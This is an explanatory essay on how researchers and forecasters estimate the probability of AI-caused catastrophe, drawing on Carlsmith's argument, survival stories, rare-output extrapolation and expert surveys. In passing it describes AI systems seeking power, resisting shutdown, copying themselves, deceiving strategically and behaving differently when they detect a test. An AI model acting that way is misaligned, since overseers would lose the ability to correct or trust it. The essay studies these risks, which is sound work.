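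Suppose that the annual chance of extinction is either one in a million or one in a hundred. An observer on another world who watches humanity survive a century should lean toward the lower figure, because it gave humanity a 99.99% chance of surviving, compared with 37% under the higher one. People on Earth could only observe that humanity had survived, whichever figure was right, so on this view they can learn almost nothing from their own survival. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this problem in the accelerator argument by modeling how fast planets have formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

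Smaller losses of control leave survivors who can report them, so the absence of such events is evidence about how likely they are. Ord and colleagues suggest using small, common disasters to test estimates of large ones. A theory that gives a probability for an AI catastrophe should also predict how often AI systems cause less serious problems, and people can check that prediction.

### Reference classes

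Another approach is to find a group of comparable past events, which forecasters call a *reference class*, and count how many ended badly. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff applied this method to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks. He notes that the best forecasters typically start from a past rate and adjust it. The table gives some of his results for a 50-year period.

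| Reference class | Bad outcome | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Other species die out | 0–67% | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Humanity dies out | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.29% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Humanity dies out | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% |

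The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of reference class. Each class is open to reasonable objections. For example, an AI system might pursue goals, which could make it more dangerous than an asteroid. But superhuman AGI is speculative, while astronomers have seen asteroids. Combining the classes in different ways, Freitas-Groff gets probabilities of extinction from AGI by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

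No invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimate in the row for inventions depends heavily on the *prior*, the belief an analyst holds before looking at the record. Under the prior that Freitas-Groff chose, the probability that the next invention will wipe out humanity is 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* harmless ones. With 81 inventions, that is 0.61%, his lowest figure. A prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives 1/(*n* + 2), or 1.2%, from the same record. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.7%. Grouping the inventions into a few broad categories makes *n* smaller and the estimate higher.

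Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a class that suits its view. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but doesn't think it defeats the exercise. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise at least shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. For example, someone who worries about AI mostly because of what humans did to other animals can see how much of their estimate rests on that comparison. Freitas-Groff offers the figures as a starting point to adjust with more specific arguments.

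### Multiplying the steps

Those arguments usually break the event into steps. Take the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: capability (C), harmful propensity (H) and an enabling environment (E). The probability that all three hold is

P(C) × P(H given C) × P(E given C and H)

With invented values of 50%, 20% and 50%, the product is 5%. The last two values are probabilities given that AI systems are capable of defeating human control, but it is easy to neglect that condition and estimate them for an ordinary AI system. Companies would be keen to use such capable systems in important places, and the report cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in their training. If these considerations raise the last two values to 40% and 80%, the product is 16%.

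Experiments can't yet supply the values. Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, and rated how well each study measured what it was meant to measure. Their overall verdict, "weakly plausible", describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is explicitly not a probability. The two available studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties can, because a realistic enough test would be irresponsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats such experiments as evidence about component capabilities, not that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

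An event that has never happened has no past frequency to measure, so people estimate its probability by judgment. The best-known attempt for AI risk is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would let them do. It gives each premise in its argument a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

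| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power harmfully, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
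| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

With this layout, readers can see how disagreeing with one premise changes the final estimate. Someone who accepts every figure except the 40% for the third premise, and would say 80% instead, ends up at about 10%. The layout also gives intermediate results, such as a 14% chance of reaching the trillion-dollar stage.

Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on his numbers. The total ranged from about 1% to 40% depending on whether he used low or high guesses for the premises, and his central estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note putting the risk above 10%. He also pointed out that the product is a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, people might build such systems out of curiosity,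 without a strong incentive.

The number of steps in an argument also affects the estimate. People are often reluctant to give any step a 99% probability. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a six-step argument at most a 53% chance of being right, and a twelve-step argument at most 28%, even if every step is certain. Using fewer steps doesn't solve this, because a single question such as "will AI systems disempower humanity?" can contain several unstated conditions that all have to hold. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his answers consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

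### Multiplying the failures of survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might survive. They consider four:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
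- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes to survival fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier routes have failed. If every route has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who puts each chance at 90% gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who puts each at 10% gets 66%.

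Doubt about individual steps lowers the risk estimate when it is built from Carlsmith's premises but raises it when it is built from survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues think this is an advantage of survival stories, because skeptics must explain how humanity will survive. For example, a skeptic who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance can keep the total risk below 5% only by believing that alignment or oversight would have a more than 75% chance of working if both plateaus failed.

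Rearranging the question this way is a useful test of consistency, but it adds no evidence, because the routes to survival and to disaster are both speculative. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a 6.25% chance of catastrophe from the four survival stories and 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises, mostly because Carlsmith's method multiplies more probabilities. The two results also don't measure quite the same thing. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and count near-extinction and a general loss of human autonomy as destruction.

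Both methods also assume that a catastrophe requires every step in one long chain to occur. But if companies release ten generations of dangerous systems, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the world avoids catastrophe only if none of the ten causes one, and the total risk is about 40%.

### Scenarios missing from the list

Neither list is complete. Critics made the same complaint about a well-known US study of nuclear reactor safety, arguing that a finite list of accidents can never cover an infinite number of possibilities. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed adding an "other" row for scenarios nobody has thought of. They did not see the gap as a reason to stop building reactors, because any alternative also has unlisted scenarios.

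The "other" row, for scenarios not on the list, needs a probability. Kaplan and Garrick noted that analysts always have one piece of evidence about these scenarios, which is that none has occurred yet, since any that had would already be on the list. Analysts can combine that evidence with a prior using Bayes' theorem, as they would for any other scenario.

The worst accident listed for the invented chemical plant from earlier was a toxic cloud, with a probability of 0.00001 a year. If similar plants have run for a combined 500 years without an unforeseen accident, the rule of three puts the upper bound for "other" at roughly 3/500, or 0.006 a year, which is 600 times the probability of the toxic cloud. The risk from accidents the analysts missed may therefore be far greater than the risk from the worst one they listed, though the record doesn't show how many people an unforeseen accident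 would kill.

For AI, the row for unlisted scenarios can raise or lower the risk estimate. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit his premises. Cappelen and colleagues suggest a possible row for "other survival stories", which would lower the estimate. If an unlisted fifth route had a 50% chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, it would cut their risk estimate from 6.25% to about 3%.

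### Extrapolating from rare outputs

Some AI failures are rare but measurable. A company may test a chatbot on a thousand prompts before millions of people use it, and a response that never appears in the test may appear every day afterward. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict such failures.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so every prompt has some probability of producing a given bad response. Jones and colleagues measured that probability even for prompts that usually get a safe answer. They then looked at how the worst probabilities grow as the set of prompts gets larger. If *p* is the probability for one of the worst prompts, −ln *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The following numbers are invented:

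| Worst prompt in | −ln *p* | Probability of a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000 attempts to elicit dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result.

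They also tested forecasts of behavior closer to loss of control. They gave a model thousands of instructions about its role, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing that answer were off by five percentage points on average. They caution that a model's choices on artificial questions may not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

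In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. They altered a model to give harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original would, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also showed that a single test can be misleading. One small model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

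This kind of extrapolation works only if use after release resembles the test in everything but size. Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts after release would come from the same source as the test prompts, and they checked forecasts up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The measurements must also be repeated for each new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test violates the assumption that real use will resemble the test.

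Even a perfect forecast would give only the probability of an output that researchers know how to recognize. Losing control of AI would take a long series of actions, along with failures by the people who should have stopped those actions. Researchers can't extrapolate the probability of that whole sequence from a thousand prompts, because the prompts don't contain a smaller version of it.

### When the argument is wrong

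Every method so far rests on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. X can happen with A true or with A false, and never both, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

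P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". A safety report provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. The second term is the contribution of *argument failure*.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues give the report's argument a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be much more likely to have been flawed than sound.

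A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Work on AI risk contains calculation errors too. Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who gives each of four survival stories a 5% to 25% chance, and report a risk of destruction between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%,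 since 0.75⁴ is 0.32.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues wrote as physicists were preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the main analysis of the black-hole risk, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Almost any allowance for error in the argument would be far larger than that figure. If the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, and disaster had a one-in-a-million chance of happening if it was wrong, the total probability of disaster would be 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

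An analysis for an earlier American collider put the chance of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The argument did contain a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom found after the collider had been running for five years.

Ord and colleagues then asked what it would take to call the new collider safe. If people would accept an expected loss of up to 1,000 deaths, and 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, the probability of disaster, P(X), could be no higher than 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

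This last number is the weakest part of their case. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and physicists had three arguments that the collider was safe. They first argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones in nature. If that was wrong too, white dwarfs and neutron stars should have been disappearing much faster than astronomers observe. Given these three arguments, a figure below 0.15% seems defensible, although that judgment could also be mistaken. The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth, but if it had destroyed the Earth, nobody would have survived to report it.

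The formula does not make every small probability suspect. The forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery. Someone may misunderstand how it works, or the organizers may have rigged it, but neither possibility is a reason to expect any particular ticket holder to win, so a tiny chance of winning stays tiny. Ord and colleagues reply similarly to the worry that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Without a plausible mechanism for disaster, dropping the pencil seems no more likely to end the world than not dropping it.

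### A confident claim that AI is safe

Loss of control over AI is not like dropping a pencil, because researchers have described mechanisms for it. Suppose that someone argues that monitoring will always catch dangerous systems in time, and concludes that the chance of catastrophe this century is one in a million. If they are 90% sure of the argument, and would put the chance at 5% without it, then

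P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

The probability is 0.5%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Someone who accepts the 5% chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong would have to be at least 99.8% sure of the argument to get the total below one in 10,000. Few arguments about technology that does not yet exist deserve that much confidence. Someone could instead reject the 5%, but they would need a separate reason to think that AI would be safe even if monitoring failed.

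The same reasoning applies to extreme pessimism. If someone is 99% sure of catastrophe because of an argument they think is 90% likely to be sound, and would estimate 5% without it, they should lower their estimate to about 90%. Moderate estimates change much less. The chance that an argument is flawed is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a million, but it doesn't help us choose between 0.5% and 20%.

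### Averaging uncertain probabilities

After all this, a person may still be torn between very different numbers. Suppose they think it equally likely that the true probability of a catastrophe is 10% or 0.01%. The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is

(10% + 0.01%) / 2 ≈ 5%

The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is

√(0.1 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0032, or about 0.3%

For a decision that depends on the chance of an event, the relevant probability is the average of the event's possible frequencies, weighted by how much one believes in each. Suppose that one basket of 10,000 coupons contains 1,000 black ones and another basket of 10,000 contains only one. Someone tosses a coin to choose a basket and then draws a coupon. Of the 20,000 equally likely draws, 1,001 are black, so the chance of a black coupon is about 5%. Kaplan and Garrick used the same method to find the probability of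 heads on the next toss of a coin whose frequency of heads is uncertain.

For an event that would kill eight billion people, the expected loss is 400 million deaths at 5% and about 25 million at 0.3%. Some forecasters prefer a version of the geometric mean for combining several people's estimates, because it stops one very high answer from dominating. But that treats the answers as noisy estimates of one number, whereas the baskets represent two ways the world could be.

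In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. Bates asked 42 people to estimate the probability of each step in a set much like Carlsmith's, this time assuming that someone invents AGI. Multiplying their average answers gives 18.7%, but Bates argues that such averages are misleading because the answers vary so widely. Every step has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so one low probability is enough to make the whole risk low, and most combinations of plausible answers give a low risk.

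Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is independently either 1% or 99%, with even odds. There are then four equally likely worlds, with risks of 0.01%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 98%. The risk is below 1% in three of them, but the average across all four is 25%, the same result as averaging each step to 50% and multiplying.

In general, if the steps vary independently, the average of their products equals the product of their averages, however wide the spread. In Bates's survey that product is 18.7%, so the 1.6% must be a different kind of summary, closer to the risk in a typical world. Both numbers can be right, but only the average should be used to calculate an expected loss. The result also depends on Carlsmith's structure, as Bates acknowledges. If there were several independent routes to disaster, one low probability would not be enough to keep the total low.

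Bates does not treat 1.6% as negligible either, and writes that it would take hard thought to agree to donate bone marrow to save a stranger if doing so carried a 1.6% chance of death. Bates mainly recommends putting more effort into finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, for example by studying how hard it will be to align AI systems with human intentions. For the person torn between 10% and 0.01%, such research could double the estimate or cut it by a factor of 500.

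## What experts and forecasters estimate for AI catastrophe

In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how much harm AI was likely to do by 2030. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) published the answers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own if they wish. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. The survey had three rounds, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

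The list had 24 risks, from biased decisions to AI-designed weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity. An expert who put 15 points on the top level was estimating a 15% chance of a catastrophe.

The full scale, which MIT FutureTech has published, covers ten kinds of harm. Three of them are enough to show how it works:

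| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
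| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of them reached. A risk was therefore catastrophic if it passed any one of ten thresholds, but these represent very different amounts of harm. If a life is valued at $5 million, a million deaths would be a loss of $5 trillion, 50 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues suspect that permanent authoritarian rule is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

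Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
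| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Two of these come close to loss of control, but neither figure is a probability of losing control. "Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems acquire skills such as deception, hacking or copying themselves, and that mass harm follows through misuse, accident or a system's own goals. This includes terrorists using an obedient system. "AI misalignment" means that systems act against human goals or values, which includes systems that misbehave and are then switched off.

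Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these results as if they were 18 independent chances of 10%, which would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely. They did not ask for the combined probability, and the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two risks.

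The drop from 21.5% to 12% is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a strict licensing system. Risks that started high dropped the most, which could mean that experts find them easier to reduce or just that they had further to fall.

Saeri and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Their experts specialize in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting. People who agree to take part in such a study may worry more than those who decline, and each expert rated the risks they work on. Experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarized the results, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the figures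 measure any danger that AI adds. If AI becomes part of everything, people may attribute to it wars and frauds that would have happened anyway. The study had no matching question about harm from all causes, so its results don't show how much harm AI would add.

### Two points on a risk curve

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower figures in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the median AI expert gave 0.35%.

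The two groups of researchers defined "catastrophe" differently. In the tournament, it meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The Delphi threshold is one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or something comparably bad.

These estimates are two points far apart on a risk curve, which gives the probability of a loss of at least a given size. The tournament's point has to be lower, since every disaster that kills 800 million people also kills one million. How much lower depends on how steeply the curve falls. If the probability shrinks by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in deaths, that factor would have to be about 4 to get from the Delphi study's 21.5% to the experts' 0.35%, and about 14 to get to the superforecasters' 0.01%. Neither factor is absurd, so the difference in thresholds could in principle explain the whole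 gap.

It probably isn't the only explanation, because Saeri and colleagues reported averages, while the tournament's figures are medians. A few very worried people can raise an average a lot. If five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 80%, the average is 21.6% but the median is 5%.

The Delphi question also covered financial harm over five years, so an expert could reasonably have added up many small losses. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected reported losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progress is slow. Interpolating for the years between gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. AI will not be responsible for all of these losses, but the example shows how a risk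 could pass the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone.

News reports can easily omit what an estimate counts as a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions". The experts had given that probability for an outcome that might kill a million people, or might cost $100 billion and kill nobody.

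To measure real disagreement, we need to compare groups that answered the same question. The first row of the next table comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The other rows come from the 2022 tournament.

| Event caused by AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
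| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters think a bad accident is slightly more likely than experts do. The experts' estimate is almost 6 times as high as the superforecasters' for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and 8 times as high for near-total extinction. The first row is four years newer than the others and comes from a different panel, so the comparison is rough. Still, the two groups seem to agree on the likelihood of less severe harm and disagree on the likelihood of the most severe outcomes.

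Both groups in the LEAP forecasts also estimated a one in four chance that a harmful event of that size, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying this by each group's probability of such an event gives about a 16% chance by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% for a single category of risk, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The Delphi panel therefore looks more pessimistic than LEAP, but by much less than a comparison of 21.5% with 0.01% would suggest.

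### Estimates of human extinction

The top level of the Delphi scale includes both a million deaths and human extinction, so it gives no separate estimate for extinction. In the tournament, the median estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Hadshar describes the arguments behind these numbers. Skeptics pointed out that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. People would also defend themselves, possibly with the help of other AI systems. Those who were more worried answered that a system might attack first to avoid being switched off, or might use up resources that people need to live. They added that defenders would have to stop every attack, since a single success would be enough.

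Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, but they still gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked where an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks should go. Experts did the same.

Surveys of AI researchers have produced higher figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% when the question asked about AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 10% when it specified that this would happen because humans could not control the systems. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Different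 people answered the two versions, and mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

Wording had an even larger effect on predictions of progress. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two answers should be close. Since wording can shift the answer by 69 years, the survey is a poor basis for distinguishing a 5% risk from a 10% one. It does show that many people who build AI systems consider extinction possible. Even among the roughly 68% who thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

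The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a small project that brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why they disagreed. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. The organizers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence about opinion in general.

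LEAP has largely replaced the tournament as a source of current estimates. In May and June 2026, its experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity, for each of two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI systems in 2030 are still only capable assistants. In the rapid-progress scenario, they match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

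| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes this as a fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Forecasters said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed 800 million people.

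The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause, which the Delphi study had not done. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%.

These estimates are not clearly higher than those from 2022. The tournament's experts put the chance of the same kind of disaster by 2100 at 12%, slightly higher than LEAP's experts do even if progress is rapid. But the tournament figure came from only 30 AI experts, and the two panels had different members, so this is weak evidence that experts have become less worried.

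### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can be based on past cases, a well-tested theory or someone's judgment. They argued that extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no theory that would allow a calculation, so the estimates rest on judgment alone. In their view, expressing these guesses as numbers makes them look like measurements.

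They also doubt that good forecasters have any special skill with such questions. Forecasters earn their reputations by predicting events that happen fairly often, so that someone can check how often they were right. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 99.99% probability that no AI catastrophe would occur by the end of 2030, and the experts gave 99.65%. If none occurs, that should raise anyone's confidence in the superforecasters over the experts by a factor of only 1.003.

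The tournament's organizers could not wait until 2100 to score people, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting what *other* participants would say. Hadshar reports that those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters had an advantage mainly in predicting each other, and many of them may have known each other's views. Skill at predicting other participants is therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy.

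Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a disputed guess about risk doesn't qualify. They conclude that governments should choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

Their critics reply that the same uncertainty that undermines an estimate of 10% also undermines one of 0.001%, and that a policy of not restricting AI also depends on a view of the risk. By the same reasoning, governments should ask whether a policy would still be adequate if the risk turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor do want policies that fit a range of estimates, but they explicitly require a net benefit only for the case where the risk is negligible.

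Another reply is a thought experiment in which we learn from a reliable message that aliens will land in 20 years, but learn nothing else about them. We would have no past landings to count and no theory of alien behavior, but hardly anyone would conclude that governments should wait. The example is a persuasive case for preparing in general, but it is less helpful in deciding how much to spend or which freedoms to limit, which are the decisions that worry Narayanan and Kapoor.

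A more practical defense is that officials act on probabilities whether or not they write them down. The Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026), a report on a conference panel, describes explicit likelihoods as useful whenever people must decide under uncertainty, as long as they update them. Written numbers also help people see where they disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends telling decision makers whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. The LEAP and tournament results partly locate the disagreement, since they show that experts and superforecasters differ much more about extinction than about serious accidents.

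None of these replies solves the problem that forecasters have no baseline for AI risk without safety efforts. For an asteroid, an astronomer can calculate the chance of impact if nobody intervenes, and a government can then decide whether to intervene. But some safety effort is part of building AI, because customers want products that work and companies therefore try to make their systems obey instructions. Forecasters have to guess how much safety effort there will be, and they usually don't state the guess. The Delphi study's two scenarios are a vague attempt to separate the danger from the response.

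Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively against relying on single figures. Nobody should set a tax or a fine by multiplying a 3% probability by the value of humanity. Their case is weaker against using the whole range of estimates. It is weaker still against estimates for less extreme events, because by 2031 or 2035 people will be able to check whether AI has caused 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event. Narayanan also co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report that introduced LEAP, so he clearly doesn't object to all forecasting.

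### The forecasters' record

Forecasts of AI progress can be scored, unlike forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's predictions with what happened on 38 questions that now have answers. The questions include four AI benchmarks: three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and gold-medal performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across the four benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

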